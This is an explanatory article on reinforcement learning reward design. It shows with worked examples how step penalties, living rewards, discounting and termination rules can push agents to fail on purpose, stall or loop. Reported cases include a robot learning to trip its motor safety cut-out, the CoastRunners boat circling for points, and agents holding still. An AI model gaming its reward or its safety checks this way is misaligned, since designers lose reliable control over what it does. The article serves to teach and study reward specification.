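# Discounting, episode termination and reward sign as sources of unintended incentives in reinforcement learning

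## Why does adding a constant to every reward change what an agent does?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number that the agent receives after each step, calculated by a rule that the task's designer writes. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs and robot controllers, and to adjust the behaviour of language models.

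An agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and the number of terms in that sum depends on how long the agent keeps going. Designers can miss this because they tend to think about each reward separately, such as the bonus for reaching a goal or the penalty for a collision. Three settings that seem like minor details therefore affect the agent's behaviour: the rules for ending an attempt, the weight given to later rewards, and whether an ordinary step earns slightly more or less than zero. A poor choice of any of these can make unwanted behaviour, such as failing on purpose or never finishing, the best way to collect reward. The simplest case is adding the same number to the reward for every step.

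### A small gridworld

In this example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a four-by-four grid and moves one cell up, down, left or right on each step. Two of the cells are exits, and entering either one gives a reward and ends the episode. The near exit is two steps to the right of the start and gives a reward of 1. The far exit is in the opposite corner, six steps away, and gives 2. All other steps give 0.

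The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, which here is just the cell it occupies. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and T is the number of steps in it. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. When outcomes are random, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over the possible outcomes. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

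We need to compare only three policies. The agent can walk straight to the near exit, walk straight to the far exit (going up first to avoid the near one), or pace forever between the start and the cell above it. Their returns are 1, 2 and 0 respectively, so the optimal policy goes to the far exit.

Most work in the field also uses a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay. With rewards R₁, R₂ and so on up to R_T, the return becomes

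G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·R_T.

At γ = 0.99, the near exit is worth 0.99, because its reward comes on the second step, and the far exit is worth 2 × 0.99⁵, or about 1.90, so the order of the policies stays the same. Discounting also keeps the sums finite when an episode has no end. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) used it for that reason in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their delivery gridworld, most steps have negative reward, and a poor policy could avoid every end state indefinitely, with an undiscounted return of minus infinity. Their discount factor of 0.999 was high enough to leave the returns of good policies almost unchanged.

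### What an ended episode is worth

The pacing policy produces an endless sequence of rewards, while the other two produce short ones. To compare them, theorists extend the short sequences by treating the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, an imaginary state in which every action earns zero reward and leads back to the same state. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes this convention. The added zeros do not change the total reward, so the same formula covers episodes that end and episodes that do not.

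Software follows the same convention. Gymnasium is an open-source library that gives reinforcement learning environments a common interface, and Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe termination, an end that the task itself brings about, as entry into an absorbing state with reward 0. An algorithm that estimates how much reward is still to come must therefore put the figure after termination at exactly zero. (Truncation, where a time limit cuts off an episode that could have continued, calls for different treatment.)

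By convention, rewards after an episode ends count as zero. An agent that can end the episode is therefore in effect comparing the total reward it expects from continuing with zero. It does better by continuing if that total is positive and by ending the episode if it is negative, whatever the designer thinks of how the episode ended. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the total for continuing but not the zero for ending, so it can change which option the agent prefers.

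### The effect of a constant

Designers often have good reason to add a constant to every reward. Suppose that a robot in a maze receives 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting. Every policy that eventually escapes has a return of 1, so the robot gains nothing by being quick and may never improve. A step penalty, which is a negative reward on every step regardless of what the agent does, fixes this. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends a reward of −1 per step until the goal for an agent that is to reach a cell in the least time on average. The return is then the negative of the time taken, so maximising the expected return minimises the mean time.

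Knox and colleagues consider changing the constant in the same gridworld from −1 to +1, or to any other positive value. Every optimal policy then avoids the goal, even though the map, the moves and the goal are unchanged.

Two reward rules that Knox presents as misaligned give a less obvious example. The first gives the agent 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The second subtracts 1 from every reward, so the agent receives 0 for each move towards the goal and −1 for any other. Both rules favour moves towards the goal, but they encourage different behaviour. Under the first, the agent maximises the number of approaching moves by endlessly stepping away and approaching again. Under the second, it minimises the number of wrong moves, and it makes none if it walks directly to the goal. Knox objects to the second rule for a different reason, which is that the designer has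 to know in advance which moves lead to the goal, and the rule breaks if somebody moves the goal.

The general result takes a few lines of algebra. Let an episode last T steps, and add a number c to the reward of each. The new return is

G′ = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)).

Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying it by γ moves every term up one place, so that S − γS leaves only the first term of the one and the last term of the other, 1 − γ^T. Dividing by 1 − γ gives S, and so

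G′ = G + c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 1, the bracket sums to T, so the addition is cT. In both cases, the agent's behaviour affects the amount added only through the length of the episode. If all policies produced episodes of the same length, all would gain the same amount. If T depends on the policy, a positive c favours policies with long episodes and a negative c favours those with short ones, and a large enough constant will outweigh any differences in what the policies achieve.

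In the small grid, at γ = 0.99, three constants produce three different optimal policies:

| Constant added to each step | Near exit (T = 2) | Far exit (T = 6) | Pacing for ever | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.00 | −3.95 | −100 | Near exit |
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.90 | 0 | Far exit |
| +1 | 2.98 | 7.75 | 100 | Pacing |

The far exit remains optimal for constants between about −0.24 and +0.02, so a small step penalty would not change the best choice here. Without discounting, the range is −0.25 to 0. The upper limit is 0 because any positive constant, collected forever, adds up to an infinite return.

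### The same constant as a single payment at the end

The added amount splits into two parts:

c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ) − γ^T · c/(1 − γ).

The term c/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect their ranking. The constant affects behaviour only through the other term, which acts as a single reward of −c/(1 − γ) with weight γ^T. The episode's last ordinary reward has weight γ^(T−1), so this one arrives a step later, as if the agent received it on entering the absorbing state. It is called the constant's equivalent terminal reward because giving it once at the end of an episode has the same effect on the ranking of policies as adding the constant to every earlier step.

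A step penalty of 0.1 means c = −0.1, so at γ = 0.99 it is equivalent to a terminal reward of 0.1/0.01 = 10, which the agent receives for ending the episode in any way the rules allow. A living reward, a positive reward for every step on which the episode continues, has the opposite effect. At 1 per step and γ = 0.99, it is equivalent to a penalty of 100 for ending the episode. These figures can be compared directly with the rewards for success and failure. If the reward for reaching the goal is 5, the step penalty of 0.1 is equivalent to a bonus twice that size for ending the episode, even by failing, which a designer may overlook because the penalty per step is small. Whether failing then becomes the best plan depends on how soon the agent could otherwise finish.

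The effect depends on how long the episode would otherwise last, because an agent that ends it later still receives the bonus of 10 for ending, but discounted. Ending now instead of k steps from now gains the agent 10(1 − γ^k), which is 0.1 for one step, about 0.96 for ten steps and about 6.3 for a hundred. The gain reaches the full 10 only if the alternative is never ending. A living reward works the same way in reverse, acting as a penalty for ending that the agent can reduce by delaying. In the small grid, a living reward of 0.02 acts like a penalty of 2 for ending, which equals the reward at the far exit, so the far exit stops being worth entering at about this point.

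The equivalent terminal reward also grows quickly as γ approaches 1. The step penalty of 0.1 is equivalent to a terminal reward of 1 at γ = 0.9, 10 at 0.99 and 100 at 0.999. Without discounting, no finite terminal reward is equivalent, because each further step of delay subtracts the full 0.1 and the total penalty has no limit.

Kostrikov and colleagues derive the same expression by supposing that the absorbing state gives a reward of r on every step, which adds γr/(1 − γ) to the final reward of the episode. Setting r to −c gives −γc/(1 − γ), which is the equivalent terminal reward moved one step earlier to coincide with the last ordinary reward. Adding c to every step before the end therefore has the same effect on the ranking of policies as subtracting c from every step after it, because only the difference between rewards before and after the end affects the ranking.

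Reward shaping, the practice of giving extra rewards as hints to speed up learning, provides a third explanation. In its best-known form, the designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode of n steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted extra rewards sum to γ^n·Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_n the last. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies the γ^n term as the one that can alter the optimal policy, since it depends on where the episode ends. A constant shift is the special case in which every state, including the last, has potential −c/(1 − γ). The extra reward per step is then c, and the γ^n term is the equivalent terminal reward. This kind of shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged if episodes never end, or always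 end in an absorbing state whose potential is zero, but a constant shift meets neither condition in a task that the agent can finish.

### When a constant makes no difference

Knox's condition for a shift to leave the set of optimal policies unchanged is that all possible trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from each state have the same length. Tasks of a fixed length satisfy this condition because every policy collects the constant the same number of times. Continuing tasks, which have no end, also satisfy it. The shift raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) under any policy, so comparisons between states or actions do not change. Typical episodic tasks, with goal states or failure states, do not satisfy the condition.

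Giving every episode the same length is enough to make the constant harmless, but it is slightly stricter than necessary. Suppose a machine has a one in a hundred chance of breaking down on every step, whatever the agent does, and a breakdown ends the episode. Episodes then vary widely in length, but every policy faces the same distribution of lengths and gains the same amount in expectation from the constant. The constant can do harm only if the policy influences episode length. It does in most interesting episodic tasks, because the agent is supposed to learn to finish quickly or avoid failure.

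Whether a task is continuing is partly the modeller's choice. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) counts a task as continuing even if somebody resets the environment from time to time, provided the rewards after a reset still matter. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes an alternative to the zero-reward absorbing state, in which the modeller makes the end of each episode lead to the start of the next and then looks for the policy with the highest average reward per step. This requires every policy to end the episode eventually, which rules out pacing forever in the small grid and leaves the two exits. The near exit earns 1 every two steps, an average of 0.5, and the far exit earns 2 every six steps, an average of 0.33. Adding a constant c to every reward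 raises both averages by c, so the near exit remains better whatever the constant.

With that immunity, however, the agent prefers the near exit. The far exit is better per episode, but the near exit is better per step if the agent keeps working indefinitely. Each answer is right for a different task, and which task applies depends on what the agent does after an episode ends. In their work on rewards learned from people's judgements, Knox and colleagues question the convention of assigning zero reward after the end for the same reason. If finishing frees the agent for other tasks that earn positive reward, a person judging its behaviour may not regard that later time as worth nothing.

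A constant can also be added to the reward without anyone choosing it. Some methods infer a reward from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour, and those preferences may leave a constant undetermined. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that in tasks whose episodes vary in length, this arbitrary value can decide whether ending the episode is desirable. One solution it gives is to include the absorbing state's endless zero-reward steps in the data, which determines the constant.

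### Why multiplying is safe

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies are optimal, because it scales every return by the same factor, however long the episodes are. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking of policies, and multiplying by zero makes them all equal. A designer can therefore measure reward in any unit, but the choice of zero point matters if the agent can affect when the episode ends.

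This may surprise readers who know utility theory, where adding a constant to every utility leaves preferences unchanged. Adding 5 to the return of every episode likewise leaves all comparisons between episodes unchanged, but adding 5 to the reward at every step raises the return of a long episode more than that of a short one. Similarly, multiplying rewards by a positive constant is sure to preserve the optimal policy only if it applies to all of them. A designer who multiplies the reward for reaching the goal by ten but leaves the step penalty as it was has changed their relative size, and may have changed the optimal policy.

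Shifting and multiplying together explain why two quite different reward rules can amount to the same task. In pole balancing, a standard exercise, the agent pushes a cart along a track to keep a hinged pole from falling. Some designers give 1 for every step the pole stays up, and others give nothing until the pole falls and then −1. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total under the first rule equals a fixed 100 minus a discounted penalty of 100 for the fall. The fixed 100 doesn't affect how policies rank, and dividing the penalty by 100 gives the second rule. (The two rules may place the penalty one step apart, which only multiplies it by γ.) This equivalence depends on discounting. At γ = 1, the penalty under the second rule is 1 whenever the pole falls, so the agent has no reason to prefer a late fall to an early one, while under the first rule it still gains from each further step.

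### Incentives in the task and biases in learning

Everything so far concerns optimal policies and follows from the rewards, the termination rules and the discount factor. Knox recommends viewing a reward function this way, as a ranking of policies by expected return, and adds that from this view "Learning is not a consideration." If the highest-ranked policy does something the designer did not want, the task contains an unintended incentive. A real agent, though, uses a learning algorithm with limited experience, and may end up with a policy much worse than the best one. Unwanted behaviour that the best policy would avoid is therefore due to a bias in learning.

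The small grid can show both. With a step penalty of 0.1 and no discounting, the direct walk to the far exit returns 1.4 and the direct walk to the near exit returns 0.8, so the far exit is still better. But an untrained agent wanders. If it takes thirty steps to reach the far exit, that episode returns 2 − 3 = −1, which is much worse than a lucky two-step walk to the near exit. An algorithm that strengthens whatever has gone well so far may then settle on the near exit without ever trying a direct walk to the far one. Wider exploration can fix this. With a step penalty of 1, however, the near exit is optimal, and more exploration or longer training will only strengthen the agent's preference for it.

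In a continuing task, adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but standard learning methods perform much worse afterwards. A possible reason is that at γ = 0.99, a shift of 1 adds 100 to the value of every state, and the learner has to estimate that shared 100 accurately before it can distinguish between actions whose values differ by perhaps 1 or 2. Kostrikov and colleagues found a related problem with the absorbing state. Adding its whole future reward as a lump sum, γr/(1 − γ), is mathematically the same as letting the algorithm build up the value step by step, but in their experiments the lump sum made training much less stable.

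Kostrikov and colleagues use the word "bias" for reward rules that can produce only positive numbers, or only negative ones, and so contain a hidden living reward or step penalty. Such a rule changes which policy is best, so in the terms used here it creates an incentive in the task.

Knox distinguishes the task's discount factor, which defines what counts as good performance, from the one engineers set inside the learning algorithm. The algorithm's factor is never higher than the task's, and in the deep reinforcement learning papers he has seen, it is usually 0.99 or lower. A lower value makes learning more stable but moves the algorithm's objective away from the task's.

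A difference between the task's discount factor and the algorithm's can hide an incentive. If the agent in the small grid receives a living reward of 0.01 and the task has no discounting, the best policy is to pace forever, because the total reward has no limit. An algorithm with a discount factor of 0.99 values pacing at only 1.00 and the far exit at about 1.96, so it learns to leave by the far exit, as the designer hoped. If an engineer later raises the algorithm's factor to 0.999 to make the agent more far-sighted, pacing becomes worth 10 and the far exit about 2.05. The agent then stops leaving the grid, although the rewards haven't changed.

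## When does a penalty per step make an agent end the episode early?

Designers often use a step penalty to make an agent finish a task quickly, since a reward of −1 per step until the goal makes the return equal to minus the number of steps taken. The penalty also helps some learning algorithms find the goal. A step penalty becomes risky when the episode can end in another way, such as a crash or a fall, because that stops the penalty too.

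### How a penalty speeds up learning

The Q-learning algorithm keeps a table that estimates, for every action in every state, the return the agent can expect after taking that action. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state.

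Suppose every action-value estimate starts at zero. If only the goal gives a reward, no estimate changes until the agent first reaches it, so the agent wanders at random until then. If every step instead gives a reward of -1, the estimate for an action falls below zero as soon as the agent tries it. Untried actions then look better than tried ones, so the agent explores far more systematically.

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when actions have predictable results, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states if the only reward is at the goal, whereas with a step penalty it grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A corridor of 20 steps illustrates the exponential growth. If one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, an agent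 that chooses at random needs about 2.1 million steps on average to get through.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared three reward schemes on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. The agent starts at the left end, moves left or right, and finishes at the right end. They gave it a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty of 1 per step, or a combination of the two, and counted how often it ranked the correct action highest. The penalty and the combination performed about equally well, and both beat the goal reward.

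They connect this result to the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. Small errors in the value estimates can hide a small gap. The gap was about 0.0024 with the goal reward, 0.0485 with the penalty and 0.0509 with both. The gaps differ because, at γ = 0.95, a penalty of 1 per step acts like a terminal reward of 1/0.05 = 20. The penalty therefore makes the gap about twenty times as large as a goal reward of 1 does, and the combination makes it about twenty-one times as large.

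The size of the gap cannot be the whole explanation. A goal reward of 20 would produce the same gap as the penalty, but the agent would still wander at first because its estimates would stay at zero until it found the goal. Early exploration depends on how the rewards compare with the initial estimates. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proves that either a step penalty or different initial values will make such problems tractable. For example, if the goal reward is 1 and every estimate starts at 1, trying an action lowers its estimate towards 0.95, so untried actions look better. A designer whose algorithm uses a table can speed up exploration this way without changing which policy is best.

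Sowerby and colleagues also tried adding milestones along the chain. They kept the penalty at 1 on most steps but reduced it to 0.7 at every third state, and the agent learned more slowly than without milestones. Milestone rewards that rose gradually towards the goal worked much better. When they used an optimiser to set a separate reward for every state, all the rewards before the goal came out negative, which kept the agent from preferring an intermediate state to the goal.

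On this chain, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, so a penalty per step can only push the agent to get there sooner. The experiment is therefore evidence about learning speed, but not about what happens when failing also ends the episode.

### The quitting condition

Suppose that success pays R after n steps, that a failing exit costs F after k steps, and that every step costs c. Without discounting, finishing returns R − cn and failing returns −F − ck. An agent does better by quitting, which here means taking the failing exit on purpose, when

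−F − ck > R − cn, or c(n − k) > R + F.

The left side is the total step penalty the agent avoids by leaving early. The right side is what it loses by leaving, which is the prize for success plus the penalty for failure.

Suppose an agent receives R = 10 for finishing a task, which takes n = 200 steps, and loses F = 1 for failing, which takes k = 10 steps. Failing avoids 190 steps of penalty but lowers the final reward by 11, so it becomes the better choice when the penalty exceeds 11/190, or about 0.058 per step. At a penalty of 0.05, finishing returns 0 and failing returns −1.5. At 0.06, finishing returns −2 and failing returns −1.6, so the best policy is to fail as soon as possible. The threshold is less than 1% of the reward for finishing, so a designer who compares only those two numbers may see no problem.

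The threshold also depends on the length of the task. If success takes 1,000 steps instead of 200, the threshold falls to 11/990, or about 0.011. A penalty that worked well on a short version of a task can therefore make quitting optimal on a longer version with the same rewards.

Discounting at γ = 0.99 lowers the threshold in the 200-step example to about 0.029, because the prize comes so late that it loses most of its weight. The penalty for failing at step 10 and most of the per-step penalties after it lose much less.

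Knox quotes a reward function from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on self-driving cars crossing intersections where the car's view is blocked. Its penalty per step is small compared with the rewards for the outcomes. The car receives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. The last two differ by 11, so without discounting, a collision gives a higher return than a successful crossing only if it ends the episode more than 1,100 steps sooner. If the car never gets across, waiting more than 1,000 further steps is worse than colliding immediately. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalties for waiting forever add up to only 1, so a collision never gives the higher return.

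### Why a weak learner quits sooner

The condition so far assumes an agent that is certain to succeed if it carries on. Let it succeed with probability p instead, and otherwise run to step n without a prize. The expected return from trying is then pR − cn, and quitting is better when

c(n − k) > pR + F.

With p = 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is 3/190, or about 0.016, compared with 0.058 for an agent that always succeeds.

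| Chance of success if the agent keeps trying | Penalty per step above which quitting is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.032 |
| 0.2 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 0.005 |

At a penalty of 0.03, a skilled agent earns 10 − 6 = 4 by finishing and −1.3 by quitting, so the optimal policy is to finish. A beginner with a 20% chance of success expects 2 − 6 = −4 from trying, so quitting is better at its current skill. Trying becomes better only when its chance of success exceeds 47%.

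The beginner can get stuck at this point. Once it quits at step 10, it no longer sees the later part of the task, so its chance of success stays near 0.2. Its estimate for trying therefore stays near −4, which is accurate for its current skill. Most algorithms choose actions by expected reward and don't account for what the agent might learn along the way. An occasional random action does little to help, because it delays the exit by only a step or two, which is too short for a full attempt at the task.

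In the previous section's terms, this is a bias in learning, since the best policy would finish the task. More practice on the later stages can correct it. When the penalty per step is above 0.058, practice makes no difference, because even a perfect agent would quit.

A table of estimates gives some protection against the trap. Under a step penalty, actions the agent hasn't tried still have estimates of zero, which is higher than the −1 for failing, so the agent keeps trying new things before it settles. Larger tasks need a neural network instead of a table. A network has no separate entry for each action, so bad experiences in one situation also lower its estimates for similar situations the agent has never visited. This makes the penalty less reliable at encouraging exploration, but the incentive to end the episode early remains.

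### A gridworld with a good exit and a bad one

The standard textbook illustration comes from the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid has four columns and three rows, with a wall in the second cell of the middle row. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth 1, and the cell just below it is an exit worth −1.

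Moves are unreliable. Each one goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each, and an agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Every ordinary cell gives the same reward, normally −0.04, and there is no discounting. Changing that one number changes the optimal policy:

| Reward in each ordinary cell | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |
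| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to the good exit and accepts the risk of slipping into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Takes a longer route from the third cell of the bottom row, to stay clear of the bad exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk of slipping into the bad exit, however long that takes |
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits |

The chapter mentions other optimal policies for the ranges in between. Chen's lecture slides, *Markov Decision Processes*, show the policies cell by cell. With the harshest penalty, the agent walks from the start along the bottom row into the bad exit, because that exit is four moves away and the good one is five.

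The quitting condition gives roughly the right figure for this switch. From the cell beside the bad exit, failing takes one move and succeeding takes two. With R = F = 1 and n − k = 1, quitting pays if a step costs more than 2, provided that moves never go astray. Slips lower the threshold, because the longer route takes extra moves on average and sometimes ends in the bad exit anyway. (Solving the equations for this cell gives a switch at about −1.65, so the last decimals of the printed −1.6284 deserve some caution.)

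Milder penalties change how much risk the agent takes. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, Chen calculates the value of each move from the third cell of the bottom row. Going left, the long way round, is worth 0.6111, and going up, past the bad exit, is worth 0.5923. The difference is so small that a slightly larger penalty reverses it. With a penalty below 0.0221, an agent beside the bad exit pushes against the wall on the opposite side until it slips up or down. This takes five attempts on average, because it slips on one attempt in five, but it can't fall into the bad exit in the meantime. Raising the penalty to make the agent faster therefore also makes it take more risks, even when the penalty is well below the level at which the agent starts failing on purpose.

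The same grid shows how an unskilled agent can gain from failing when a skilled one would not. In *MDP*, Hahsler implements a version that charges 0.04 for each ordinary move. In simulation, the optimal policy averages about 0.74. A policy with one randomly chosen action for each cell never reached an exit in 1,000 episodes and scored −4 every time, because Hahsler cut each episode off after 100 moves. Walking straight into the bad exit without slipping would have returned −1.12. An agent that still behaves like the random policy would therefore improve greatly by learning to enter the bad exit, although the penalty is about forty times too small to make that optimal.

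Sowerby and colleagues also used this grid, which has a failing exit that their chain lacked. They generated about ten million random reward functions, and only about 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, led to the intended policy. They then used their optimiser to set the three rewards. It reduced the step penalty from 0.04 to 0.0223 and the reward for the good exit from 1 to 0.6119, and left the bad exit at −1. This lowered the penalty from 2% to about 1.4% of the difference between the two exits. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action was correct 88,364 times, compared with 83,666 times under the textbook rewards. The gain is modest and the reward for the good exit changed at the same time, but the result suggests that a larger penalty doesn't always speed up learning when failure is possible.

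### Agents that learned to fail

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, measured the effect in simulation and on a real robot. In one simulated task, the agent balances a double pendulum, two hinged poles on a moving cart, and the episode ends if the poles fall. The original reward is positive, at most 10 per step. Kobayashi made a second version by subtracting 10 from every reward, so even perfect balancing earned at most 0.

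He trained agents for 2,000 episodes on each version, with two physics simulators and with versions of two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC. The agents followed the usual convention that the value after termination is zero. Their average scores over twelve runs were:

| Simulator | Algorithm | Positive rewards | Negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | PPO version | 5,500.9 | 35.6 |
| MuJoCo | SAC version | 8,662.3 | 35.5 |
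| PyBullet | PPO version | 8,341.4 | 140.5 |
| PyBullet | SAC version | 7,458.2 | 139.7 |

The scores must be calculated from the original rewards, since the shifted ones could not add up to a positive number. An agent earning the maximum reward at every step would score about 35 in four steps. Bad luck in training is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the twelve runs in each condition with negative rewards scored almost the same, with standard deviations between 0.0 and 3.5. With positive rewards, the standard deviations were in the thousands.

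Kobayashi attributes the failure to an overestimate. The agent's value estimates for ordinary states are negative, so the zero after a fall looks better, and the agent repeats the fall. But zero is the correct value if no reward follows the end of the episode. Balancing has no reward for finishing and no separate penalty for falling, so R and F are both zero in the quitting condition, and any step penalty makes falling early worthwhile. The incentive is part of the shifted task, so a better learner would fall just as quickly.

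Another comparison supports this explanation. Kobayashi kept the negative rewards and lowered only the value that the agent assigns to the end of an episode. Average scores in MuJoCo rose from 35.6 to 6,019.9 with PPO and from 35.5 to 8,132.1 with SAC.

The physical robot was a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar. Its task was to swing as far as possible with all its joints moving together. Its reward was always negative, between 0 and −4 per step, and came closer to zero as the swinging improved. For safety, the episode ended if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. Otherwise it lasted 300 steps, or about 15 seconds.

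Under every method Kobayashi tried, the robot began to overload its motors after some training. When the value after termination was set to zero, the robot then learned to trigger the cut-out that protected the motors as quickly as possible, which stopped the negative rewards. It learned the swinging motion only when Kobayashi deliberately lowered that value. Kobayashi ran three trials per method on a single robot, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur on hardware but gives little idea of how common it is.

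The same rule for ending episodes discourages failure if ordinary steps earn positive rewards. In *DeepMimic* (2018), where simulated characters learn physical skills from example motions, a fall ends the episode, so the character loses the reward it could have earned in the remaining time. Ending the episode at a fall also improves the training data, which early in training would otherwise consist largely of characters struggling on the ground. A designer who removes this rule to avoid giving the agent an incentive to quit would lose that benefit.

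*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that idealised agents that consider a very broad class of possible environments seek death if all rewards are negative and avoid it if all rewards are positive. In its model, the probabilities of the agent's next observations can add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of death, after which nothing more happens.

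The paper also considers using the effect as a safety measure. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. But an agent that seeks its own destruction may do damage in the process, and according to the paper, giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

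## When does a reward per step make an agent stall or avoid being stopped?

Unlike a step penalty, which gives an agent a reason to end the episode early, a living reward encourages it to keep the episode going. Designers use living rewards mainly for robots and simulated characters that have to stay upright, because the agent then earns reward for each step without a fall. If completing the task also ends the episode, success cuts off the living reward just as a fall does, so the agent may collect more reward by leaving the task unfinished.

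### The stalling condition

Suppose an agent can finish a task at any moment for a reward of R, and each step of waiting pays a living reward of c. Finishing now returns R. Waiting one step and then finishing returns c + γR, because the prize arrives a step later and loses a little of its weight. Waiting is better when

c + γR > R, or c > (1 − γ)R.

The right side is the value the prize loses when it is delayed by one step. With R = 10 and γ = 0.99, that loss is 0.1, so the agent waits if the living reward is above 0.1.

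After waiting a step, the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it waits again and never finishes. The return from waiting k steps and then finishing shows why there is no middle course:

c(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) + γ^k·R.

This is a weighted average of c/(1 − γ), the value of waiting forever, and R, the value of finishing at once. A longer wait moves weight from R to c/(1 − γ), so the best k is either zero or infinity. At a living reward of 0.09, waiting forever is worth 9 and the agent finishes immediately, but raising the reward to 0.11 makes waiting forever worth 11, so the agent never finishes.

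Unlike the threshold for quitting under a step penalty, this one doesn't depend on the distance to the goal, because the agent also collects the living reward on the way there. But distance does make the right choice harder to learn. At a living reward of 0.05, waiting forever is worth 5, and an agent beside the goal gets 5 more by finishing than by waiting. An agent 200 steps away gets only about 0.67 more by heading for the goal, and modest errors in its value estimates can hide that difference.

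A less skilled agent stalls at a lower living reward. If an attempt to finish succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends the episode with nothing, the attempt is worth pR, and the agent stalls when the living reward c exceeds (1 − γ)pR. With a one in five chance of success, a living reward above 0.02 is enough to make the agent stall. Stalling then deprives the agent of practice at finishing, as quitting does.

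Without discounting, a reward is worth the same however late it arrives, so any positive living reward makes waiting forever the best plan. With a known time limit, the best plan can be to wait until the last step and then finish. Suppose the episode stops after 1,000 steps, the living reward is 0.2 and the reward for finishing is 10. Finishing on the first step returns 10, waiting until the time runs out returns 200, and waiting 999 steps before finishing on the last one returns 209.8. A designer who checked only whether the agent completed the task would miss the delay.

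To follow that plan, the agent needs information about how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-state game with the same structure, in which the agent should stay put until the final step and then jump. An agent without this information cannot learn to do so.

### Loops that pay for progress

An agent can stall while moving if it is rewarded for progress towards the goal but not penalised for moving away. Knox's rule, which gives 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move, has this flaw. An agent that repeatedly steps away and back gets 1 for each pair of steps, equivalent to a living reward of about 0.5. By the stalling condition, at γ = 0.99, the reward for reaching the goal would have to be about 50 to make finishing worthwhile. If each step away instead gave a reward of −1, each pair would add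 up to roughly zero.

Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, it rode in circles near the start. Ng, Harada and Russell discussed this case in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), which introduced potential-based shaping. With this method, an agent that retreats loses the reward it gained by advancing.

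OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that got into a loop in CoastRunners, a commercial boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for getting round the course, but OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappear after being knocked over, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

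According to OpenAI, the boat scored more by circling than an agent could get by completing the course normally, so more training would not have sent it to the finish. The game has no explicit living reward, but its reappearing targets have the same effect, because the agent can collect points from them only until the race ends.

### Simulated robots that stand still

The standard locomotion tasks have no goal that ends the episode. A simulated body earns reward for moving forward, loses a little reward for effort and, in many of the tasks, receives a living reward until it falls. An agent that can walk without falling receives both the living reward and the reward for moving, so it earns more than one that stands, however large the living reward is. The stalling condition therefore does not explain why agents in these tasks sometimes learn to stand still.

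Pardo and colleagues saw an agent stall in Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot. They trained the agent with PPO, without discounting and without telling it how much time remained. It learned to actively hold its position and collect the bonus for staying alive. Hopping forward would have earned more, so the stalling came from a bias in learning. The missing time information probably contributed, because the agent couldn't tell whether a given posture came near the start of an episode, with a large return still to collect, or near the end, with almost none. Across their locomotion tasks, agents without this information often did very badly when there was no discounting.

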